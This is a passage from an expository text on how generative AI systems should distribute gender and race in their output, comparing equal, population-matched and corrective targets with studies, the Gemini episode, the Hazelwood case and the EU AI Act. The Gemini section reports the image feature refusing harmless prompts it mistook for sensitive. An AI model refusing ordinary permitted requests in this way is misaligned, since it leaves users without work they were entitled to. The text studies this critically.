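Quotas only make sense for a batch of outputs, because when a user asks for a single picture of a person, equal shares can only mean that each group is equally likely to appear. Dimgba and colleagues tested batches with language models from 2024. For each of 25 occupational groups, they requested 24 short stories at a time about professionals and counted how often a batch had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

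| Model | Plain request (%) | Request for equal numbers (%) | Request with the model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 64 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 84 | 68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40 | 44 | 32 |

For the last column, the researchers showed the model the counts from its earlier stories, asked it to explain them, and added the explanation to a new request for equal numbers. This improved Claude's results, but GPT-4 Turbo did worse than with the plain request. Women outnumbered men in 68% of its occupational groups, and men outnumbered women in none.

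A fair coin would produce an exact 12–12 split in only 16% of batches, so even the plain requests produced exactly even lists more often than chance would. This evenness is a property of the whole list, and we can infer little from it about what someone who asks for one story would get. The count is also strict, since a list of 13 women and 11 men fails it just as a list of 24 women would. Overall, women made up between 50% and 54% of the characters for every model and every kind of request, so anyone who checked only the total would have seen success.

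### Equal shares of which groups?

The main technical objection to a uniform target is that the shares depend on how someone has divided people into groups. With four racial categories, Asian, Black, Latino and white, each gets 25%. If someone splits "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian, each of the five categories gets 20%, and Asians together get 40%. Black, Latino and white people each lose a fifth of their share, even though nobody has changed their mind about what any group deserves.

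Papers differ in the categories they use. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator with a reward that is higher for pictures of rarer groups and falls to zero for every group once the counts are equal. One of its five racial groups is "Others", so its target, taken literally, requires a fifth of the people pictured to belong to none of the four named groups.

| Study | Categories | Share of each |
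|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | white, Middle Eastern and Latino together; East and Southeast Asian together; Black; Indian | 25% |
| Dimgba and colleagues | European; African; Asian, Pacific Islander and Middle Eastern together; Hispanic or Latino | 25% |
| Fu and colleagues | white; Black; Asian; Latino; Middle Eastern | 20% |
| Chen and colleagues | white; Black; Asian; Indian; Others | 20% |

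One study groups Middle Eastern people with white and Latino people, and another groups them with Asians. In both, the target for the combined group is a quarter. A third study treats Middle Eastern people as a separate group with a target of a fifth. A generator could meet the target in either of the first two studies without ever drawing a Middle Eastern person.

Shen and colleagues merged seven categories into four because their classifiers had trouble telling some of them apart. With the original seven, equal shares would have given white, Middle Eastern and Latino people 43% together instead of 25%, and Black people 14% instead of 25%. The classifiers' limits therefore changed the target more than many disagreements about fairness would.

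The principle of indifference has the same problem. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle, discussed the problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Suppose someone knows nothing about the size of any country and has to guess where a man comes from. If the options are France, Ireland and Great Britain, France gets a probability of one third. If the options are France and the British Isles, it gets one half, although the person has learned nothing new about France.

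Keynes proposed to apply the principle only to alternatives that cannot be divided into further alternatives of the same kind. This restriction weakens the argument from ignorance, because racial groups can almost always be divided further, and the natural place to stop is the individual. If every working developer in the United States has the same chance of being the one in the picture, women appear 20% of the time, so the restricted principle supports the population-matched target.

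### Attempts to fix the categories

Someone who relies on the moral argument can reply that some divisions matter more than others. Nesting the categories would let East Asians and South Asians divide the Asian quarter between them without changing any other group's share, but the choice of top-level categories would still need a justification. Indians get 25% if they have their own top-level category, as in the study by Shen and colleagues, but 12.5% if they are one of two branches under "Asian".

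A history of exclusion could supply that justification. It explains why a designer should count race and gender but not handedness, and it fits the moral argument because it identifies the groups that have been denied equal standing. But different countries have excluded different groups. Caste, for example, matters a great deal in India but appears in none of the category lists above. History can also support both broad and narrow groupings. The United States singled out Chinese labourers for exclusion in 1882 and barred most immigration from Asia in 1924, so American history gives grounds for counting Chinese people separately and for counting Asians as one group. And if past injustice determines which groups to count, it is hard to see why it should not also affect the size of their shares, which would make the target a corrective one.

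Another reply is to replace racial categories with a scale of skin tones and spread the output evenly over it. Balestri used three such scales. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and came from research on how skin reacts to the sun, mostly in pale populations, so it distinguishes dark tones poorly. The Monk scale has ten tones and covers the darker end better. Equal shares for the six Fitzpatrick types would produce a different set of people from equal shares for the ten Monk tones. A continuous scale must still be divided into steps, and spacing them equally by perceived colour would not be a reason to show equal numbers of people at each step.

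Skin tone is also hard to measure, since lighting can shift a face by more than one step on the Monk scale. More importantly, measuring it misses much of what people care about when they complain about race. Skin tones in Balestri's Gemini pictures ranged well into the middle of the scales, partly because the women often wore blush. Yet the classifier labelled 95.9% of the 1,600 people white and none of them Black or Asian.

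The objection is weaker for gender, where two categories cover most people and are rarely subdivided. Even here, adding non-binary people as a third equal category would cut women's share from a half to a third. Shen and colleagues and Dimgba and colleagues count only women and men, and both acknowledge this as a limitation. For race, an equal-shares target is incomplete without a list of groups and a reason for choosing that list.

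### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini app that generated pictures of people. Within three weeks it had become the best-known failed attempt to diversify a system's output. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over apparent refusals to draw white people. Google suspended the feature and, a day later, published an explanation, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

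Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Gemini has users all over the world, he wrote, so someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people and probably does not want only one ethnicity. Google had tuned the feature to show such a range. But he added that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

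Raghavan gave two causes for the failure. The tuning for variety made no exception for requests where variety was plainly wrong, and the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts that it mistook for sensitive ones. He wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to produce inaccurate historical pictures or to refuse to show any particular group.

Google promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". Michigan Public (2024) reported that he also announced structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and adversarial testing.

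Raghavan does not mention equal shares or any other numerical target, and he does not explain how the tuning worked. His phrase "a range of people" is closer to the inclusive sense of "representative", in which every group should appear. The episode is therefore evidence about a policy of showing variety everywhere, and only indirectly about a uniform target.

Google has since resumed generating pictures of people, but the newer output hardly balances variety and accuracy. In January 2026, Balestri tested a Gemini model on the kind of request for which Raghavan had said users would want a range of people, and 96% of the pictures showed a white person. Balestri used a different model through a programming interface, so the result does not prove that Google reversed its policy. Light skin also dominated in *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which tested several image generators with gender-neutral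 prompts for twelve occupations.

### The factuality tax

A few months after the episode, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Los Angeles measured how much a request for diversity reduces the accuracy of generated images. For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, they assembled 756 test cases, each a type of participant in a real historical event. A language model used Wikipedia passages to label which racial groups or genders had taken part. Two people checked a sample of 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

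Wan and colleagues asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show the faces of representative participants. They could not test Gemini because Google had suspended its ability to generate pictures of people. They used a plain prompt first, then added either a request for people "from diverse gender / racial groups" or a conditional clause about whether anyone could have the role regardless of gender or race. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders. The table gives the results for DALL·E 3.

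| Prompt | Racial groups correct (%) | Excess racial groups (%) | Genders correct (%) | Excess genders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 5.2 |
| "Diverse" | 56.6 | 28.4 | 71.7 | 21.3 |
| "Irrespective" | 56.4 | 31.0 | 69.7 | 21.1 |
| "Diverse" with facts | 68.6 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 8.5 |
| "Irrespective" with facts | 69.5 | 14.4 | 79.3 | 0.9 |

A group counts as correct if it is in the picture and took part in the event, or if it is absent from both. The excess is the number of groups shown beyond those that took part, as a percentage of all possible groups. With seven possible racial groups, pictures from the plain prompt showed about 1.3 too many on average, and those from the "irrespective" prompt showed about 2.2 too many.

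Wan and colleagues report that the damage was a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity and an 11% loss of accuracy. The first figure averages four percentage increases and is high mainly because divergence for gender was very small under the plain prompt. The loss of accuracy amounts to about 8 percentage points. That loss matters, but the diversity prompts worsened a weakness that already existed. Without any request for diversity, DALL·E 3 was wrong about more than a third of the racial groups, and Stable Diffusion did about as badly, at 63.7% correct.

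For the last two rows, a language model read relevant Wikipedia passages and added the facts about who took part to the prompt. This made the racial groups more accurate under the diversity prompts than under the plain prompt, and the results for gender were about as good as before. Asking the language model to think step by step without looking anything up was less reliable. It restored most of the accuracy for race but hardly any for gender, because the model sometimes wrote that only men had been present and then planned to add women anyway. A system that checks the facts first can therefore ask for variety without losing accuracy, at least on cases that have a Wikipedia article.

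### Whether the episode refutes equal shares

Neither argument for equal shares supports the view that the Gemini pictures refute, which is that every picture of people should show equal shares. The argument from ignorance applies only where the request leaves the group open, and "a German soldier in 1943" largely settles it. Equal standing does not require false history either. A racially mixed picture of the American Founding Fathers, an example Wan and colleagues use, hides the fact that the men who founded the country excluded other people, so someone who cares about the standing of those people has a reason to object to it.

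Some of the complaints even presuppose something like a uniform target. If Gemini refused to draw white people or mostly left them out, it gave them less than an equal share, so an advocate of equal shares could have made the same criticism.

It is harder to decide which cases have fixed facts. Fu and colleagues tested their method on "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", and count it as a strength that the people in the pictures remained mostly men. Every king of France was a man, so showing a woman in that role is an error. But a medieval blacksmith could have been a woman, though unusually, so one woman among many smiths would not be an error. For most of the past, the exact shares are unknown, so *Synthetic History* (2025), which tests how image generators depict past centuries, uses a language model's estimates of who did what and describes them as a coarse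 approximation.

A critic could object that the share of women among American software developers is also a fact, and ask why facts about the past should override equal shares if facts about the present don't. The best answer is that a picture of a female king of France is wrong on its own, whereas a picture of a female software developer is not, because there are many such people. Only a whole set of pictures, such as a hundred developers of whom half are women, could misrepresent the profession, and only if viewers have reason to take the set as a claim about who works in it.

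## Shares that match a real population

For the hundred pictures of software developers, a target matched to the US workforce means 20 women. This kind of target is most appealing when viewers will take the pictures as a description of the world. If a magazine illustrates an article on the technology industry with generated developers, half of them women, its readers may get a false impression of who works in it.

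People make plans based on what they believe about the world, so accurate proportions are as useful to people who dislike them as to people who are content with them. A girl considering a career in computing may want to know that about four in five of her colleagues would be men, whether that discourages or motivates her. A politician deciding whether to fund training for women needs to know that there is a gap, and pictures in which half the computing workers are women suggest that it has already closed.

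Official figures are also harder to manipulate than ideals. A company that sets its own ideal can choose one that its product already meets, but it cannot change the share of women among developers that a statistics office publishes independently, using a public method. Official tables cover hundreds of occupations, including many for which nobody has a considered view of the ideal share.

Most existing systems would still count as biased if the target were the real workforce, because they exaggerate stereotypes beyond the real shares. Critics object that those shares partly reflect injustice and that copying them is not a neutral choice, though both objections can hold even if the figures are accurate. It is also unclear which population a system should match, since there are many real ones.

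### Patients who match the disease

A population-matched target is most clearly useful in medicine, because who gets a disease is a fact that affects what a doctor should conclude. Under a target of equal shares, half of the prostate cancer patients a model describes would have to be women. Medical teachers use vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients, to train students to recognise a disease, and a language model can write them in seconds.

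In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, invent patients for 18 diagnoses. They ran ten different prompts 100 times each per diagnosis, which gave 1,000 patients for each disease. They then compared the patients' race and gender with published estimates of who has the disease in the United States.

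GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in who gets a disease. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. GPT-4 described the patient as Black 966 times out of 1,000, and as a Black woman 810 times. Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are more common in women, and when GPT-4 gave a gender, 97% and 96% of those patients were women. It also described men more often than women for COVID-19 and colon cancer, which are about as common in both. Hispanic and Asian patients generally appeared too rarely, but they appeared too often for hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

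Zack and colleagues warn that such cases could lead doctors to overestimate the risk for Black women and underestimate it for everyone else. A short calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose that Black people make up a share b of the population and that their risk is r times everyone else's. Their share of the patients is then

s = br / (br + 1 − b)

If Black people are 13% of the population, roughly the US figure, and have sarcoidosis at three times the rate of everyone else, they make up 31% of patients. For them to make up 96.6%, as in GPT-4's vignettes, their rate would have to be about 190 times as high. A student who took the vignettes for a fair sample would greatly overestimate the share of sarcoidosis patients who are Black, and might not think of the disease when a white patient had it.

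The formula also shows that a set of cases can be accurate in one country and inaccurate in another. With the same risk ratio of 3, Black people would make up only 3% of patients in a country where they are 1% of the population. Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 that the request came from a medical educator in a particular country. Mentioning the United States changed little, while mentioning Canada or Norway produced more white patients for most diseases. GPT-4 still generated too many Black patients with sarcoidosis and too many Asian patients with hepatitis B, compared with US estimates.

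Asking GPT-4 to consider who actually gets the disease had little effect. Asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and too many Black patients for every disease, regardless of the real prevalence. Vague requests for diversity caused a similar overcorrection in image generators.

Later models have not reliably done better. Docking, Li and colleagues repeated the test in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Both models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers generated 36,000 vignettes for the same 18 conditions and told the models that the patients were from the United States. They counted a condition as significantly misrepresented if a group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points.

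| Model | Conditions with race misrepresented | Conditions with gender misrepresented | Median excess of Black patients (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 |

The GPT-4 row comes from the earlier study's published results, so small differences between the rows mean little. The two newer models date from early 2025 and are no longer current. Still, the tripled excess of Black patients in o3-mini is hard to dismiss. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 vignettes and found that it described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group without citing figures. The model then assigned the patient to that group, in effect describing the typical patient every time.

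*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* found that GPT-4 overrepresented men among the patients it invented for 14 of 15 cardiovascular conditions, by 30 percentage points on average. It made 90% of heart failure patients men, when the real share is about half. The later GPT-4o did somewhat better. It overrepresented men for 11 of the conditions, by 19 points on average, and women for the other four. Making models larger does not seem to solve the problem either. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven models that wrote artificial health records for 20 diseases. It found racial bias in all of them, and the larger models often clearly overrepresented one gender.

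Even in medicine, matching the population isn't always best. If three quarters of the patients with a disease are women, a student who reads five cases drawn at random in that proportion has a 24% chance of never seeing a male patient. A teacher might sensibly include at least one, which would make the cases "representative" in the inclusive sense. Prevalence figures also depend largely on who received a diagnosis. If doctors have tended to miss a disease in women, a model that matches the figures will teach students to miss it in women too.

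### Occupations compared with the workforce

The equivalent test for image generators uses labour statistics. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, asked DALL·E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in various occupations, without specifying a gender, race or age. They kept the first 50 pictures of people for each occupation and had three crowd workers label each picture. They compared the share of women in each occupation with 2022 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. DALL·E 2 came within 5 percentage points of the official share in 8 of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion in 7.

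The five-point band is strict for so few pictures. For an occupation that is half women, a generator with the right odds would miss the band about half the time by chance. But such a generator should still pass in more than half of the 43 occupations, so the two real generators were far from the right proportions. DALL·E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers. It drew no Black people in 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion drew none in 37%.

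Naik and Nushi also report high correlations between the generators' shares of women and the official ones, 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Correlation hardly penalises exaggeration, so a generator can score this high by putting the occupations in roughly the right order, even if most of its shares are badly wrong. Suppose women's real shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across occupations. A generator that drew only men wherever men were the majority, and only women everywhere else, would also have a correlation of 0.87.

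These generators are now several years old, but the pattern seems to have lasted. In a 2026 literature review, Smith and colleagues concluded that image generators consistently deviate from real-world baselines, often by showing too few women and minorities in high-status occupations. In a small example from Raza and colleagues in 2025, Imagen 4 and Grok-2 drew a total of 20 software engineers, none of them women. If both generators had drawn women 20% of the time, the chance of this would have been about 1%.

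Naik and Nushi write that a generator whose shares match the workforce is not necessarily fair, because the real shares are themselves biased, and that a match shows only that the generator does not make things worse. They also note that their figures cover only the United States, although people use both generators elsewhere.

### Which population?

When pictures are supposed to describe an occupation, the workforce in that occupation is the natural population to match. For a prompt such as "a person walking a dog", which usually doesn't describe a job, the obvious alternatives are the population of a country or of the world, the product's users, and the people in the training data.

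The choice of population matters more for some traits than for others. For gender, the national and world populations are both about half women, so matching either one means aiming for equal shares, and only matching the workforce gives a different target. For race, the choice of country matters a great deal. A set of faces that matches the population of the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, will look very different from one that matches the population of Asia, which has about 60%.

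Pictures that matched the world population would not match any actual place, though a global company may choose that target because it does not favour any one country's users. A hundred doctors pictured in those proportions would not resemble the staff of a hospital in Lagos, Lyon or Lima. Someone in Lagos who asks for "a doctor" could reasonably expect a Nigerian one, in which case the right population depends on where the user is or where the user wants the picture to be set.

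Matching the people who use the product has some appeal because it lets users see themselves in the images. But if a generator draws a group so badly that its members stop using the product, their share of the users falls, and under this target the generator should then draw even fewer of them. The accuracy argument doesn't support this target either, since few people who ask for a picture of a doctor want to learn about the product's other users.

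Someone who has chosen a country and an occupation must still decide whether to match the people who work in that occupation now or those who are entering it. A workforce includes people hired over about forty years, so its proportions can lag far behind those of current hiring. A student might learn more about her future colleagues from the newest recruits.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a probability right for one group can be wrong for another. Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, describe an imaginary cancer patient who is 68, Black, married, well off, a heavy drinker and a non-smoker. Each of these facts puts him in a group with its own chance of survival, and some suggest better odds while others suggest worse.

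Rutherford and colleagues studied brain-scan models that work like a paediatrician's growth chart. Such a model learns the normal range for a brain measurement from a large reference group and reports how far a patient is from it. Researchers often interpret a large deviation as a sign of possible illness. Rutherford and colleagues found racial disparities in these scores, and adding race to the model did not easily remove them. A patient may therefore look abnormal because the reference group contained few people like them.

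Knowing how the viewer will use the result often narrows the choice of population considerably, but an underspecified prompt does not include that information.

### The training data as the population

A company might say that its image generator simply reflects its training data. This is also a claim about a population, the people in the training pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested it in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* using Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a public set of captioned pictures from the web.

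They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an" followed by the occupation. For comparison, they selected training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation. Their measure of amplification was

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. The measure is positive if the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures. For engineers, 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones showed women. These shares are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which suggests that the generator considerably amplified the imbalance in its data.

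But more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts did not. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. The captions gave the gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 mechanics in the data are women. Removing the captions that mention gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women make up only about 10% of those left. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the remaining captions, so a generator that had learned from them faithfully would draw about 10% women.

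Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts. They removed captions that mentioned gender, selected captions with wording close to the prompt, and then did both. Finally, they used the training captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) | Share of the original gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 | 100 |
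| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 69 |
| Captions worded like the prompts | 6.76 | 54 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 | 5 |

With comparable captions, about a third of the apparent amplification remains. The last row makes the generator look slightly better than it is, because many of those captions specified a gender and the generator nearly always drew it. With only the captions that did not mention gender, the remaining gap was 2.05 points, about a sixth of the original.

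Most of the apparent amplification thus came from comparing the generator with the wrong part of its training data. That choice also affected what the words meant. In the full set of captions, "president" often referred to the head of a company or an association, whereas the generator drew heads of state. The wording of the prompt also affected the gender balance, as "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

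These results support the claim that Stable Diffusion largely reflects its training data, but they do not make that data a good target. Seshadri and colleagues note that comparing a generator with its training data answers a different question from comparing it with real-world statistics. A web collection records which pictures people chose to post and how they captioned them. The argument from accuracy is about the world, so it supports copying a web collection's proportions only if a user wants to know what the web looks like.

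### The teachers of Hazelwood

American courts have argued for decades about which population to use, and the choice can decide whether an employer has broken the law. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) is an unusually clear example. The federal government had sued a school district in the suburbs of St. Louis, Missouri, for discriminating against Black teachers. Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, had applied to public employers since March 1972. Over the next two school years, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, 15 of whom were Black.

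The government compared this record with the share of Black teachers in St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis combined, which was 15.4% in 1970. Hazelwood wanted to leave out the city, which had a policy of keeping its teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the share was 5.7%.

The Court asked how many Black teachers an employer would hire if race played no part, and how much that number might vary by chance. If a proportion p of the pool is Black and the employer hires n people, the expected number of Black hires is np. The standard deviation, which measures the typical variation due to chance, is √(np(1 − p)).

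With the city included:

- The expected number of Black teachers is 405 × 0.154 ≈ 62.
- The standard deviation is √(405 × 0.154 × 0.846) ≈ 7.3.
- The actual number, 15, is about 6.5 standard deviations too low.

With the city excluded:

- The expected number is 405 × 0.057 ≈ 23.
- The standard deviation is √(405 × 0.057 × 0.943) ≈ 4.7.
- The actual number is about 1.7 standard deviations too low.

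The Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as grounds to doubt that hiring had been random with respect to race. The same 15 teachers are therefore strong evidence of discrimination when compared with one population and weak evidence when compared with the other. The Court wrote that what hiring figures prove "obviously depends upon the figures to which they are compared".

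The trial court had instead compared teachers with pupils, and saw no significance in the small number of Black teachers because there were also few Black pupils. In the 1972–73 school year, 576 of Hazelwood's 25,166 pupils were Black, or 2.3%. By that standard, about 9 of the 405 teachers would be Black, and the district hired more than that. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the comparison as a basic misunderstanding, because the district hires from qualified teachers, not from its pupils. It added that the general population can be a suitable benchmark for jobs such as truck driving, which many people can do or learn fairly easily.

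The Court sent the case back to the trial court, which could choose 5.7%, 15.4% or a figure in between. Only a figure very close to Hazelwood's own would have kept the shortfall below two standard deviations. The shortfall passes two standard deviations once the benchmark rises to about 6.1%, and three at about 7.7%. Some other districts in the county had teaching staffs that were 10% Black, and by that benchmark the shortfall is 4.2 standard deviations.

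Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought the case should have ended there. About a third of Hazelwood's new teachers had been living in the city when the district hired them, so he saw no reason to leave the city out of the benchmark. He said the district had hired too few Black teachers even against the 5.7% benchmark, and one of his clerks calculated that chance alone would produce so large a shortfall only about 5% of the time. The lower benchmark weakened the statistical evidence against Hazelwood but was not evidence in the district's favour.

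The record also shows the difference between a workforce and its recent hires. In 1973–74, 22 of Hazelwood's 1,231 teachers were Black, more than five standard deviations below the number expected under even the 5.7% benchmark. But the district had hired many of those teachers before Title VII applied to it, so the racial makeup of the whole staff could not establish whether the district had broken that law since.

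To choose the benchmark, the trial court would have to find out how much the city's policy had changed the make-up of the city's staff, and whether the policy had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood. Census tables cannot show this, because it depends on what would have happened without the policy. The figures were official and undisputed, but each side could pick the one that suited it. This weakens the argument that official statistics are hard to manipulate, because people can choose which table to use even if they cannot easily change the numbers in it.

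The Court used the population as evidence. It expected fair hiring to eventually produce a workforce roughly like the pool, but noted that Title VII "imposes no requirement that a work force mirror the general population". In the terms used for image generators, the pool was a reference distribution, not a normative target. A large gap between the workforce and the pool called for an explanation, which the employer could try to give.

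### What European law requires of training data

The European Union's AI Act also leaves the choice of population partly open. Article 10 sets rules for the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Developers must also take account of the system's particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, to the extent that its purpose requires.

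The relevant population is therefore the people a system will affect in the place where it operates. For a tool that screens applicants to Portuguese hospitals, that means the applicants, not the hospital managers who use the tool or the population of Europe. This is close to the approach in Hazelwood, where the relevant pool was the people the district could have hired.

Article 10 does not set a share for each group. "Sufficiently representative" could mean that the data mirrors the applicants, or that it contains enough people from every group for the tool to work well on all of them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's experiment on census data showed that these aims can require different samples. The reference to the intended purpose seems to allow either reading, since a developer could argue that a tool cannot serve its purpose if it fails for a small group. Article 10 also concerns the data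 that goes into a system, and does not require the list of recommended candidates to match the applicants. An ordinary image generator that draws software developers would not normally count as high-risk.

The rule does not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Technical standards were supposed to specify the requirements, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

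### What official statistics leave out

Even after someone has chosen a population, the official figures for it may be an incomplete target because they leave out some groups. The US labour survey records people as male or female, so a generator that matched it exactly would never draw anyone as non-binary. Until 2024, the federal standard on race counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so statistics collected under that standard include no separate share for them.

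Researchers often remove further groups because they are too small to analyse. Rutherford and colleagues left Native Americans out of their brain-scan study for this reason, and they also excluded people of mixed race. They could not establish the racial make-up of the existing models' reference group because many of the original studies had not collected or shared that information. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that their medical categories omit Native American, multiracial, non-binary and transgender people.

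Other groups overlap. In US labour statistics, a Hispanic person can be of any race, so the published percentages for white, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers can add up to more than 100. Suppose an occupation is 80% white, 12% Black and 8% Asian, and 20% of the workers are also Hispanic, for a total of 120%. If all the Hispanic workers are white and a researcher counts them only as Hispanic, the white share falls to 60%. If the researcher scales all four figures down to total 100%, the white share is 67% and the Hispanic share 17%. Both targets come from the same official table, but their white shares differ by about 7 points, more than the five-point band in Naik and Nushi's audit.

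Job titles cause similar trouble because people do not write prompts using official occupational categories. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) matched "a housekeeper" with maids and housekeeping cleaners, "a pilot" with aircraft pilots and flight engineers, and "a nurse" with two categories, registered nurses and nurse practitioners. These matches are sensible, but a user who asks for a pilot probably does not have flight engineers in mind, and the official share of women combines both occupations.

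The same word can also refer to different people in different countries. Rutherford and colleagues used a British and an American collection of brain scans, and both had an "Asian" group. The British group consisted largely of people with roots in countries such as India and Bangladesh, and the American one probably of people with roots in East Asia. Two generators could therefore both meet a target of 10% Asian people but produce faces that have little in common. The French census does not ask about race, so a company that wanted to match the racial make-up of French software developers would have no official figure to use.

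## Shares a just society would produce

A corrective target is the share that a just society would have produced, or a higher share that would help make up for past injustice. Official figures can be complete and correct and still reflect injustice. If teachers, employers or colleagues kept some women out of software development, a generator that matches the workforce by drawing 20% of developers as women repeats the result of that exclusion. Equal shares may also miss the target, because nobody knows whether women would be exactly half of all developers in a just society.

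*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) separates two problems that people call "biased data". Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is. Credit records, for instance, may leave out loans that immigrants repaid to informal lenders. Societal bias is a fault in the world itself, which accurate data will record. Even a perfect measure of crime would still be biased in this moral sense, because crime rates also reflect how a society defines crime.

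Mitchell and colleagues describe a chain that starts with an ideal but achievable world, continues with the actual world and ends with the world that the data record. An image generator that reproduces the shares in its training images reflects the recorded world. One that follows labour statistics is meant to reflect the actual world, and one with a corrective target is meant to reflect the ideal one. Better surveys can bring the data closer to the world as it is, but they cannot measure who would be a developer in a just society.

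### Two assumptions about what the data measure

An admissions officer wants to know how able an applicant is but sees only test scores and grades. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, call the qualities that a decision should ideally rest on the construct space, and the measurements that stand in for them the observed space. Nobody can inspect the construct space, so anyone who claims that a procedure is fair has to assume something about it. They describe two assumptions:

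- **"What you see is what you get."** The measurements closely reflect the true qualities, so a difference between groups on paper is a real difference.
- **"We're all equal."** Every group has nearly the same spread of true qualities, so a difference between groups on paper comes from distorted measurement.

If what you see is what you get, so that records reflect ability, a college that makes similar decisions about applicants with similar records treats similar people alike, even if it admits two groups at very different rates. If the groups are really equal and the records are distorted, the same procedure carries the distortion into admissions decisions, and the college should admit the groups at equal rates. Friedler and colleagues prove that equal rates are then non-discriminatory in their sense, meaning that the whole process does not increase the difference between the groups. But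 if the groups differ in ability, equal rates discriminate against the abler group, because some of its members are rejected while less able members of the other group are admitted.

"We're all equal" also has a weaker reading, and corrective targets mostly rely on it. On this reading, groups may differ in ability by the time their members apply, but the college should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues treat both readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same. The readings need different justifications, though, because evidence could refute the claim that the groups are equally able, while the claim that a bad school should not count against applicants is a moral one.

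The shares a just society would produce depend heavily on the age at which people are compared. Friedler and colleagues, drawing on the economist John Roemer, note that people disagree about when society should stop equalizing opportunity and start holding individuals responsible for their own choices. Most adults who can write software today are men, but presumably about half of the newborns who could learn to write it are girls. Someone who defends workforce shares as fair, and not only as accurate, has to explain why the comparison should start with adults.

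### When past injustice calls for equal rates

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, divide the path from birth to decision into finer steps. People are born with some potential, their lives turn it into realised abilities, and tests and CVs measure those abilities. Distortion at the last step is measurement bias. They use "life's bias" for whatever makes people with the same potential end up with different abilities.

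They illustrate the difference with an example from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, in which women have worse records of repaying loans than men. If this is because lenders gave men more time to pay, the records misstate how reliable the women are, which is measurement bias. If it is because more of the women are single parents, who find it harder to repay, it is life's bias, and a perfectly accurate credit record would still contain it. In both cases the women are disadvantaged by something they did not choose.

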